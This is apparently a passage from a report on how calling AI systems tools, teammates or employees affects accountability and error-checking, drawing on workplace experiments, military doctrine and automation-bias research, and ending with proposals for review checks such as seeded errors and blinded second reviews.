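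Such an experiment would have to be large. The results from Wiles and colleagues imply that managers' own shares have a standard deviation of about 31 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the label's effects in the two kinds of organisation, each group would need about:

*n* = (2 × 2.8 × 31 / 10)² ≈ 300 managers

Comparing three kinds of drafter across two kinds of organisation would take 1,800 managers, and varying the drafter's autonomy would take more. Firms that list AI on their organisation charts might still differ from other firms in other ways. A large company could address this by randomly choosing which departments list the agent on their charts.

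### The responsibility gap

People who build AI into products also worry about who will be held responsible for its mistakes. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. Participants kept returning to the distinction between a tool and a teammate, though the interviewers did not suggest either word. They were comfortable with a language model that made suggestions while a person decided. Once a model feels like a collaborator, one researcher said, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore."

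This uncertainty made the designers more cautious. Some teams could not establish who would be accountable, so they delayed, restricted or abandoned technically capable systems. Others added review steps or narrowed the model's task. One engineer said the breakthrough came from making the role clearer, not from improving the model. Several participants did value a model as a brainstorming partner, as long as a person still owned the final decision.

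Uncertainty about responsibility made the designers more cautious, whereas the managers who felt less accountable for ALEX-3's work also caught fewer errors. This may be because designers can hold a system back before anyone depends on it, while a manager with five budgets to approve is under pressure to sign. Interviews also record what people say they do, which can be more careful than what they do.

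*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) describes similar worries about "manager clone agents," AI systems that would speak or act on a manager's behalf. Managers and workers in its workshops disagreed about who should take the blame for what a clone said. One manager imagined staff relying on a distorted message from the manager's avatar when "no one owns it."

As Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004), there may be cases in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer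 is responsible, because a working candle should not explode.

This arrangement fails when a machine learns while it operates. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, missing an important meeting. The user did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. If neither had enough control over the lift, it would be unjust to blame either of them. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either accept the gap or stop using such machines, and he considers stopping unrealistic.

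Matthias rejects the idea of having a human expert check and take responsibility for the decisions of a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system was meant for places with no expert available. He adds that if every machine could have an expert to supervise it, nobody would need the machine. Yet many companies now put a human reviewer behind an AI agent, because checking takes less time than drafting. This closes the responsibility gap only if the reviewer can realistically find the errors. A manager who signs a budget is on record as approving it, but has no control over mistakes that no reasonable check would reveal.

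The designers' interviews and the clone workshops fit the idea of a responsibility gap, because people could not say who would be responsible for a bad outcome. They don't show Matthias's stronger claim that nobody deserved to be held responsible. The managers' experiment fits less well, because the errors were in documents the managers had in front of them, and those who shifted accountability to ALEX-3 could still correct its work.

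### The moral crumple zone

Organisations often fill a responsibility gap by blaming whoever is nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied major accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The term describes cases in which people wrongly hold a human responsible who had limited control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research, explains that while a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Epstein and colleagues give the everyday example of a passenger who shouts at an airline's desk clerk about a cancelled flight.

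The lending studies come closest to showing this in an experiment, since participants assigned extra responsibility to a human without evidence that the human had caused the harm. But a moral crumple zone requires the human to have had little control, and participants were not told how much control the employee had. If the loan officer could easily have overruled the AI, giving the officer more of the responsibility might be fair. A better test would be to describe one employee who was free to reject the AI's recommendations and another who was not, and check whether people blamed the second less.

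Real workplaces have both kinds of employee. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that clinicians using AI to help with diagnosis were expected to evaluate its suggestions and overrule them when necessary. But in some systems for managing staff, the AI's recommendation was the default instruction, and workers had to justify departing from it. Blaming one of these workers for following a bad recommendation would be a much better example of Elish's idea than blaming a doctor who had ignored a clear warning sign.

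In the art experiment, calling the AI an agent moved fines from the artist to the technologist. This finding doesn't fit either idea neatly, because responsibility neither disappeared nor fell more heavily on the person closest to the result.

A manager could also feel less responsible for an AI employee's work at sign-off and then get more of the blame once it has caused harm. No study has followed the same managers through both stages, but the earlier example of a $12 check shows what could happen. A manager who expected to bear 40% of the loss valued the check at $10 and skipped it. If the firm later holds the manager responsible for 60%, the check was actually worth $15 to the manager, more than it cost.

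## How armed forces use the idea of a machine teammate

Armed forces try to settle who is responsible for a machine's mistakes before any happen, because commanders answer for what happens under their command. In other organisations, a manager may learn only after a mistake whether people will blame the AI employee or the person who signed off on its work. Armed forces also talk about human-machine teams more than most organisations do, so their official texts have to reconcile treating a machine as part of the team with holding a human responsible for it.

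### What the British mean by a team

The fullest British account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note that guides planning for future forces but does not give troops orders. In May 2026 the ministry still listed it online, with no notice of withdrawal or replacement. The British Army (2022) later titled its approach to robotics "Generating Human-Machine Teams". Walker and Smeddle (2024) wrote about "human-machine teamed decision-makers" in *Decision-making*, a text written in preparation for a separate concept note on command and control.

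The ministry defines a human-machine team as "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems". This definition concerns how well a force works, not how a soldier should regard a robot. The 2018 note calls machines tools, "AI assistants" and a "flexible pool of assets" that many operators can call on. It states that risk "will remain a human responsibility", and an annex adds that no machine in the foreseeable future will have ethical or legal autonomy. On paper, then, including machines in a team doesn't conflict with keeping humans responsible.

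The note comes closest to treating machines as colleagues when it discusses mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and leaves subordinates free to decide how to achieve it. The ministry wants commanders to give machines more freedom when the risk is low and less when it is high. But a drone can't be court-martialled for misusing that freedom, as a lieutenant can, so giving a machine more freedom adds to what the human has to answer for.

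It also gives the human more to watch. The ministry warns that monitoring "holds people's attention poorly", and that someone who has not been engaged finds it very hard to become alert in a crisis. In British trials in 2016, operators could cope with four or five systems at once, as long as none needed concentrated attention. According to the ministry, an operator can sustain watching four video feeds, but flying one aircraft through difficult terrain under threat takes all of their attention, so they will ignore the other systems whether or not they mean to.

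A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose each machine needs its operator's full attention 5% of the time, and that these moments occur independently. The chance that at least two of *n* machines need it at once is:

P(two or more) = 1 − 0.95^*n* − *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n* − 1)

| Machines per operator | At least one needs full attention | Two or more need it at once |
|---|---|---|
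| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

The figures would be worse in combat, because an attack tends to cause trouble for many machines at once. The ministry reports that operators in other trials controlled swarms of 80 or more drones when each swarm appeared to them as a single entity. Presenting the drones this way solves the problem of steering them but doesn't help anyone notice that one of them has misidentified a vehicle.

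The ministry's safeguard is an automated alert that gives the human enough time to understand the situation and act. This works for faults the machine can detect, such as a lost signal. But a machine that makes an error with high confidence raises no alert, and automation bias leads people to miss problems that the machine doesn't flag. The ministry also warns that AI may filter information until only one choice looks rational, producing "the illusion of a human made decision". A commander would then be responsible for a decision that the software had in effect already made, and could end up in the moral crumple zone.

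Parts of the note are out of date. It states that its assumptions hold only for narrow AI, and it assigns people the work involving context and ambiguity because machines of the time did that work badly. Current models can interpret images, write computer programs and carry out long tasks, so a planner can't simply copy that division of labour. The warnings about attention are less dated because they concern people.

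### What the American directive asks of people

American policy on autonomous weapons focuses less on teams. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, which require staff to take care with AI and remain "responsible" for how they develop, deploy and use it.

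The word "appropriate" is broad. Under the directive, a weapon must complete an engagement within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before it continues. A weapon that stays within its limits can therefore continue without further input. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless quotes an official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". An operator who set the limits an hour ago is in the loop in a much weaker sense than one who approves each shot.

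The directive requires the interface to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Klein, Woods and colleagues asked for much the same in 2004 when they described automation that would be a good "team player", but the department doesn't ask anyone to think of a weapon as a colleague.

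These rules may change soon, or may have changed already. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

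Under the memorandum, commanders at every level "remain personally accountable" for the obligations it describes, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft Senate defence bill would go further by writing "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" into law. Like the directive, the bill calls for appropriate human judgment. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would look like.

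Other Western military terms also suggest partnership with machines. The US Air Force calls the drones it is developing to fly with crewed fighters "collaborative combat aircraft", and the US Army has used "human-machine integrated formations" for units that combine soldiers and robots. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, nevertheless require clear human responsibility and assign none to the machine.

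### "It should be your teammate"

The plainest official use of "teammate" concerns office software. In December 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial language models, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. The department announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* that the site would cultivate an "AI-first" workforce.

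Pete Hegseth, the secretary in charge of the Pentagon, told every member of his department to log in to a new AI tool and start using it "immediately", according to an official news story, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Some employees suspected that the pop-up inviting them to use it was a cybersecurity test, but posters and an email from Hegseth reassured them. He wrote that AI should be part of their "battle rhythm" every day and that "it should be your teammate", then began his next sentence with "By mastering this tool".

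Hegseth used the two words only a sentence apart, so he probably didn't intend either as a careful account of the system's role. But "teammate" appears alongside the instruction to use AI every day. The official who discussed responsibility with NOTUS used "tool" instead, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of "any AI tool" lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Anthropic made a similar switch in its text about Cowork.

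GenAI.mil includes a reminder to double-check everything it provides. Lopez then adds, perhaps as a joke, that Hegseth "provided that validation". The secretary's endorsement may persuade people that the website is genuine, but it doesn't show whether the figures in a clerk's draft are right.

Following the reminder also uses up time the system is meant to save. Suppose a memo takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 10 with AI, and checking every fact in the AI draft takes another 35. An employee who follows the reminder saves 15 minutes, while one who ignores it saves 50 and will, for a while, look like the better adopter of AI.

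Fortune (2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million by the end of August 2026. The department was then adding military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, repeats Hegseth's line about the teammate and suggests that staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion". A second opinion helps more when the models make different mistakes. If one model gives ten wrong answers and another independently repeats only one of them, comparing the two exposes nine. If both models learned from the same faulty sources and share six of the mistakes, the comparison exposes only four, and the user becomes more confident in the other six.

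Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so the department's most detailed rules on human judgment don't cover the AI that its secretary calls a teammate. The new ChatGPT service is for planning, policy, logistics and administration. This work is much closer to what the managers did when they reviewed ALEX-3's budgets than to firing a missile, although a wrong quantity in a logistics plan can still leave a unit without fuel.

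People using GenAI.mil remain responsible even when the software is called a teammate, but their leaders have urged them to use AI more and said little about how thoroughly to check it. It is unknown whether the word "teammate" affected their checking. The email also gave an order, set a deadline of "immediately" and carried a cabinet secretary's authority, any of which could have had more influence than the word.

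### Two ways to run an air defence system

Real weapons provide better evidence about oversight than official emails. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot can track, classify and engage incoming missiles with little human help. It had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the Patriot crew had very little time to question that classification.

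A very accurate system can still be wrong half the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose an air-defence battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile and mistakes one of those aircraft for a missile. It will classify about 99.99% of what it tracks correctly, but half of its alarms will be false, and a crew that fires at every alarm will shoot down as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The crew can't judge how reliable an alarm is from months of watching the system classify aircraft correctly.

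The UK Ministry of Defence quotes an American general, Michael Vane, on the difficulty of staying vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The quotation comes from *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report by John Hawley, a psychologist who spent years studying the Patriot system for the US Army. Hawley blamed the shootdowns partly on crews who had learned to trust the system without question and whose training had not prepared them to supervise it.

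*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system for ships. Both are highly automated and do similar work. The Army relied more on Patriot's automatic operation, while the Navy kept its crews more closely involved and trained them to understand and adjust the automation. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's practices can encourage or restrain automation bias, even when the technology is similar.

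This comparison of two organisations can't isolate the effect of training, because a ship's crew and a land battery also differ in their surroundings, staffing and experience. Closer human involvement also brings its own errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which had Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

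The Army and the Navy differed in how they trained people and how much they let the automation do, but not in whether they called it a teammate, so neither case tested the effect of that label. If anything, the comparison suggests that a crew can come to trust a machine too much even when everyone regards it as equipment.

It also points to a gap in Directive 3000.09, which generally requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as Patriot and Aegis do, provided they target objects, not people. The exemption is understandable because a human may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles, but it covers the kind of situation in which supervision has failed before.

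Besides speed, outdated records can hinder human oversight. In 2026, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS writes that the strike brought scrutiny to the military's use of AI to identify targets, though its report doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school. But an officer who checked an AI's target list against the same outdated records would have found no mismatch.

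### Who changes their mind when an AI disagrees

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on military advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human or an AI, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so.

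People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they know.

If the pattern holds among soldiers, a mass rollout with a short online course and a few weeks of using GenAI.mil could take someone from knowing little about AI and being wary of it to relying on it too much. However, the researchers did not train anyone. They compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so those who knew more may also have differed in other ways. The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

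The experiment tested descriptions of who was giving the advice and how good it was, but it did not compare an AI "tool" with an AI "teammate". Walliser's missile defence game came closer to that comparison, but Walliser did not count the mistakes people caught.

### Soldiers who named their robots

The strongest feelings about military machines seem to have developed without any official label such as "teammate". For her 2013 dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they used to inspect and disarm explosives. They understood that the robots were tools, but some named their robots, and some described feeling angry or sad when one was destroyed.

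These robots had almost no autonomy, since a person steered them by remote control. Day after day, they were exposed to dangers that soldiers would otherwise have faced. People can apparently grow fond of a machine that doesn't think or even seem to.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, repeats two stories from a 2009 news article. One soldier, in tears, brought a robot called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop and asked whether the staff could put it back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. Anecdotes can't show how common such behaviour is, and the second soldier may have had a practical reason, such as the unit needing the robot to deal with the next bomb.

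Carpenter's interviewees told her that their feelings did not affect their decisions. People are not always good judges of that, but there is no measurement to check their accounts against. Attachment threatens a different part of oversight than trust does, because it can make people reluctant to intervene even when they detect a fault. A soldier who loves a robot may notice at once that its arm is malfunctioning and still hesitate to send it towards a bomb.

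### The human as handler

Wood argues that people should model their relationship with military AI on the one between a soldier and a combat dog. A well-trained, reliable dog can still do something its handler did not want. The handler can't know what the dog is thinking, but learns when it is likely to misbehave, decides when to let it off the leash, and is responsible for what it does.

Wood considers other comparisons and finds them less apt. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but children under the stress of war are far too unpredictable, and the comparison also brings in the wrong of using children as soldiers at all. Others compare a person and machine working as one to a centaur, which is half human and half horse. Wood thinks this hides the machine's capacity to do things its human partner did not intend.

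The proposal depends on separating several kinds of trust. Wood draws on research by Malle and Ullman to distinguish between trusting a system to be reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles every time but ignore nearby civilians. Another might strike less often because its designers made it hold back when civilians are present. The first is more reliable at striking, but a commander could reasonably trust the second more. Many of the label experiments used a single question about trust, which would not capture this difference.

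Handlers would work with a system throughout its life:

- During training, they would see the data and the system's mistakes, and would try to trick or break it themselves.
- In the field, they would judge whether using it was lawful in the circumstances, and would halt a strike if it wasn't, even when an officer had ordered them to carry out the task.
- Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

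Much of this approach fits the evidence from other settings. It gives the person a clear role and a lot of practice with failures, and practice in coordinating helped drone crews in the experiment by Johnson, Demir and colleagues. It also ranks the machine below the human, and in the storeroom experiment by Hinds and colleagues, students felt most responsible when they worked with a machine-like robot that was their subordinate.

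Yet Wood also insists that handlers should view AI systems as teammates rather than tools that they "use". He doesn't think the systems are really agents, but he argues that a person who thinks of an unpredictable system as a kind of hammer will be careless with it, while someone who thinks of it as a partner will expect it to have a will of its own. In his account, the human still "calls the shots" and bears the responsibility.

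### Objections to the handler model

That last step is the weakest part of Wood's conceptual argument, because nobody has tested it, and the experiments on labels give it little support. The word "employee" did not help the managers in the ALEX-3 experiment catch more errors. The word "teammate" did lead students to see more agency in an AI, as Wood would hope, but they also trusted it more as a result. Wood needs people to become more watchful because they see an independent partner, but they may relax because they see a competent one. An instructor could also just tell trainees that the system is unpredictable and show them how it fails.

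The whole model depends on familiarity, which may not produce the instinct for trouble that Wood expects. A dog often gives some sign before it misbehaves, and its handler finds out within seconds whether the hunch was right. A language model's wrong answers read much like its right ones, and an error may go unnoticed for months. Without cues and feedback, people with long experience of a system mostly learn that it is usually right, as participants in the circuit-board experiment may have learned from the robot's run of correct marks. Wood does want handlers to provoke failures during training, which should help, but only with the kinds of failure they think to provoke.

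The dog-handler model is also based on a lasting partnership between one person and one system, which is not how armed forces plan to use AI. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a pool of machines that any suitable operator can pick up and release. Wood wants handlers to be present from training onwards, and warns that buying a finished AI is like buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey. The 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil are in that position, because Google, OpenAI and the makers of Grok trained the models. When one of these companies replaces its model, a user's experience with the old one may no longer apply, and the user may not notice the change.

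Wood raises some objections himself. He wants tighter human control than a dog would need, because a fault in networked software can spread across many weapons at once, while one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Machines also fail for reasons that don't apply to animals, such as poisoned training data or electronic interference. A handler may also dismiss an AI's display of loyalty as programming, whereas a dog's loyalty can be sincere.

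Naming a handler makes it clear whom to hold responsible, and Wood presents this as an answer to the responsibility gap. It works if the handler can foresee the danger and has time to act. A Patriot operator with seconds to overrule a classification would be no better able to do so if called a handler. Matthias's objection about control would still apply, even though it would be clear whom to blame.

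The objection Wood takes most seriously is that a bond close enough to make someone a good handler may also make them unwilling to lose the machine. He suggests pairing the handler with an AI program that crews can load into different vehicles, so that the army could sacrifice a vehicle and keep the partner. But the handler would then be loyal to the software, which someone has to be willing to switch off or replace when it is faulty.

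## Choosing the words and designing the checks

Few offices can give an AI system a handler who has worked with it since training, but every organisation chooses what to call the system and how people will check its work. The evidence doesn't justify great confidence in any particular word, but it does suggest that "teammate" and "employee" carry some risk. A company should therefore use them only if it expects some benefit.

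Wiles and colleagues didn't find that calling AI an "employee" increased interest in adopting it, which is the most obvious benefit the label might have. Among managers whose organisations had no AI agents on an organisation chart, about 90% of those who read about the AI tool said they wanted to adopt AI tools at work. The "employee" description lowered that share by 3.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also lowered the share who were excited about AI by about 6 points, a result significant only at the 10% level. Since nearly everyone already wanted to adopt AI, the label had little room to increase interest, and a more reluctant workforce might respond differently.

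### What each word is likely to change

| Word | What it probably changes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Keeps the user in the author's role; people see less of a mind in the system than with "teammate" | Fairly good for beliefs, but in most organisations it doesn't seem to raise the share of errors caught |
| Support | May suggest slightly less agency than "teammate" | One experiment, with a difference just short of significance |
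| Assistant | Suggests a subordinate who helps someone else do the job | Little direct evidence |
| Teammate | Raises perceived agency and often trust; may make people worry about their jobs | Several experiments on attitudes, which did not count missed errors |
| Employee | Where AI is already on the chart, may lower the share of errors caught and shift accountability to the AI | One experiment, in a subgroup; no significant average effect |

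"Tool" is the safest default because it makes clear that the work belongs to the person using it. But it can mislead people when the software acts by itself. Heath Ledger, the imaginary accounts payable agent, schedules routine invoices with nobody watching, and a clerk who hears "tool" may assume it does nothing until somebody uses it. An announcement should say which steps the system takes alone, whichever word it uses. "Assistant" is a reasonable choice where "tool" sounds cold, though that is a judgement about tone.

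Some management scholars, by contrast, recommend treating AI agents more like employees. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises leaders to give agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while people stay responsible for oversight and risk. A firm can do all of this without calling the software an employee. Fuller expects the approach to improve adoption. The experiment with ALEX-3 doesn't contradict that, because it varied how the AI was described, not how a firm manages its agents.

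### Names, charts and "Kevin made a mistake"

Staff who work with several agents need a way to refer to each one. A name like "Invoice Matcher 2" identifies the agent, its purpose and its version. A human name adds warmth, but it may also lead people to trust the software more than its performance justifies. We don't know how much of this comes from the name itself, because Iris the car also had a voice, and ALEX-3 was presented as having six months' tenure and a manager.

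Organisations draw charts to show either how work flows or who reports to whom. An agent belongs on a workflow chart, because people tracing an error need to know which steps software performs. On a reporting chart, the firm can show the person responsible for the agent and list the agent among that person's duties. Managers may also prefer this to giving the agent its own position. In firms without AI on a chart, 58% of managers who read about the tool said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with AI agents on the chart. One manager quoted by Krass thought that putting them there would make staff feel replaceable.

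Removing AI agents from an org chart may not make managers check more carefully, and asking them how carefully they check won't show whether it does. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 66% of managers with AI on the org chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of the others. But when both groups reviewed the "tool" documents, those with AI on the chart caught no more of the errors (recall of 0.37, against 0.42 for the others).

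"Kevin made a mistake" may accurately describe what went wrong, but it leaves out the person who approved the work. A fuller version would be "Kevin read the day as the month, and I approved the payment without checking the date." This keeps the diagnosis that whoever maintains the software needs, whereas "I made a mistake" would hide a fault that is likely to recur. If the reviewer had no reasonable chance of catching the error, the agent's owner should be the one to say, "Kevin misread the date, and I hadn't asked anyone to check dates." As Wiles puts it in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, "Every agent is owned by a person."

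Blaming the software may also fail outside the firm. Tunguz's *What happens when a new employee brings their agent to work?* quotes a Utah law that bars a company from defending itself by saying that a generative AI tool made the unlawful statement.

### A deployment notice, before and after

Suppose the firm announces its accounts payable agent like this:

> Meet Heath Ledger, the newest member of our team! Heath never sleeps and he loves invoices. From Monday he'll take care of matching and approvals, so you can get on with more important work. If Heath slips up, please be patient. He's still learning!

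Nobody who reads this could tell who answers for a wrong payment or what they are supposed to check. It is also inaccurate, because a human manager still has to release the money. A better notice can be just as friendly:

> From Monday we'll use Invoice Matcher, an AI system that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts approval memos. We hope it will save everyone a lot of typing. It can schedule routine invoices by itself, but only Priya Shah can release the money, and she answers for every payment. If you sign a memo, you answer for having checked it, so please open the invoice and compare the supplier, amount and date. In our trial, about 1 match in 20 was wrong, most often when a supplier had changed its invoice format. If something looks odd, stop the payment and tell Priya; nobody will mind the delay.

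The warmth in this version comes from the firm, not the software. The notice gives reviewers their own duty because naming only Priya could lead everyone else to feel that checking was Priya's job. The invitation to stop a payment also matters, because people who expect a scolding tend to keep quiet, as the health worker in Rajasthan did after a supervisor's public rebuke.

The request for help follows a common piece of advice about organisational change. Kathy Gersch, who runs the consultancy Kotter, says in *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026) that people tire of change when they feel it is "being done to them". This comes from a consultant's experience rather than an experiment, but following it does no harm.

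Staff will read the notice once but the memos every day, so the line at the top of each memo may matter more. "Heath has checked this for you!" encourages reviewers to sign quickly, whereas "Draft from Invoice Matcher, awaiting your check" makes it clear that the work is unfinished.

### How much a warning helps

The sentence about 1 match in 20 is a warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), researchers at the University of Deusto in Spain, tested similar warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They asked people to imagine being clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each image showed a tissue sample with dark and light cells, and a simple rule, such as "mostly dark means positive", gave the right answer. Everyone had to show in practice rounds that they could apply the rule.

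Participants then classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had one particular mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Finally, the researchers told participants that the AI was disconnected and had them classify 25 more samples alone.

The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people online, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but received no advice.

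| Experiment and message | Misleading samples wrong, first 60 samples | Same kind of sample wrong, last 25 samples (no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

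Warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments. In the third, a warning made little difference on the misleading samples, where people who had the AI's advice did far worse than people working alone. The AI's advice was wrong on ten of the 60 samples. People corrected most of those errors, but across all the samples they still made about 3.8 errors each with the warning and 3.9 without it, compared with 1.9 for people who had no AI.

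The experiment got this result partly because its task was so easy. Managers reviewing budgets miss most errors, so a good AI system could improve their overall accuracy even if it sometimes misled them. The experiment is a better guide to work that people already do well without AI.

A firm should certainly publish its system's error rate, but how it words the figure may not matter much. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the rate of success, but their direct comparison doesn't establish this, because they found no significant difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct". The clear difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure at all, and it appeared only in the second half of the misleading samples that came with advice.

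The right-hand column shows that people can adopt an AI's mistakes and keep making them without it. In the third experiment, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than the no-AI group after the AI was gone, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from this. The evidence is only suggestive, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly at this stage.

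People followed bad advice even when they knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of each advised group said they had noticed errors, and they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the people who had read no figure gave the most accurate estimate but still followed the most bad advice. A reviewer who knows how often a system fails still doesn't know which items are wrong. A warning about a specific weakness, such as invoices in a new format, might therefore help more than a general one, though these experiments didn't test that. They also didn't call the AI a teammate or an employee, so they can't show whether a warning offsets the effect of a label.

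### Checks that work whatever the system is called

Researchers also appear not to have tested whether any other measure a firm might use counters a label effect, so the case for each is an inference from related evidence.

| Measure | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Named human owner | A recommendation by Wiles and colleagues; people monitored more when they expected individual feedback |
| Minimum review standard | A recommendation by Wiles and colleagues |
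| Escalation only after a full first review | A recommendation by Wiles and colleagues |
| Blinded second review | Experiments with pairs of human inspectors |
| Seeded errors | Experiments on feedback and on rare errors |
| Warnings | Three experiments with mixed results |

Naming an owner is meant to raise *s*, the share of the loss that somebody feels is theirs. This works only if the owner has the authority to act, for example to pause the system, refuse an upgrade or ask for more reviewers. Without that authority, the owner is only someone for the firm to blame. Large firms will also need to limit how many agents one person can own and name a deputy for when the owner is away.

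A minimum review standard should specify what the reviewer has to produce. Rules about time spent or pages opened are easier to enforce, but the people who missed defects on circuit boards that a robot had already inspected would have satisfied them. A firm could require reviewers to copy certain figures from the source documents before they accept or reject a draft, so that accepting a figure takes as much work as rejecting it, unlike in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

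Wiles and colleagues suggest minimum standards, especially for high-stakes decisions. For routine work, a firm may prefer to check a sample, which is a good way to find out whether a system is faulty. If 5% of invoices are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^60). But sampling gives little protection against any particular mistake, so every large payment needs to be checked.

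Escalation should add to the first review. If everybody requests a second review, as nearly all the managers did when it was free, the second reviewer can't learn from the request where to look. A firm could ask the first reviewer to finish checking, list the errors found and name the figure or question that still worries them. More paperwork may discourage a nervous junior from speaking up, so anyone should still be able to stop a payment quickly without filling in a form.

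In a blinded second review, the second person sees the draft but not the first person's marks. If two reviewers each catch 30% of the errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.70² = 51%. One manager working under the "tool" label caught 37%, so a blinded second review could more than offset the label effect. The real gain would be smaller than this calculation suggests because both reviewers tend to miss the hardest errors, and a second review also doubles the reviewing time.

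A stricter version hides the AI's answer as well. The second reviewer works out the figure from the source documents before comparing it with the draft. This is too slow to use for everything, but it guards against the habits that people in the Deusto experiments picked up from the AI. Some firms already require a second reviewer. According to Tunguz, after a week of serious incidents, at least one of which involved its AI coding assistant, Amazon required two people to review every code change for 90 days. How much this protects the firm depends partly on whether the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the change.

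Seeded errors are mistakes that a firm plants in some documents, records, and removes before anyone uses the documents. They let the firm measure recall and give reviewers individual feedback. They also prevent the long runs without an error that may have dulled people's attention in the circuit-board experiment. Finally, they give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted errors, their recall is 0.40. If they also find 12 real errors, the documents probably contained about 12 / 0.40 = 30, so about 18 remain.

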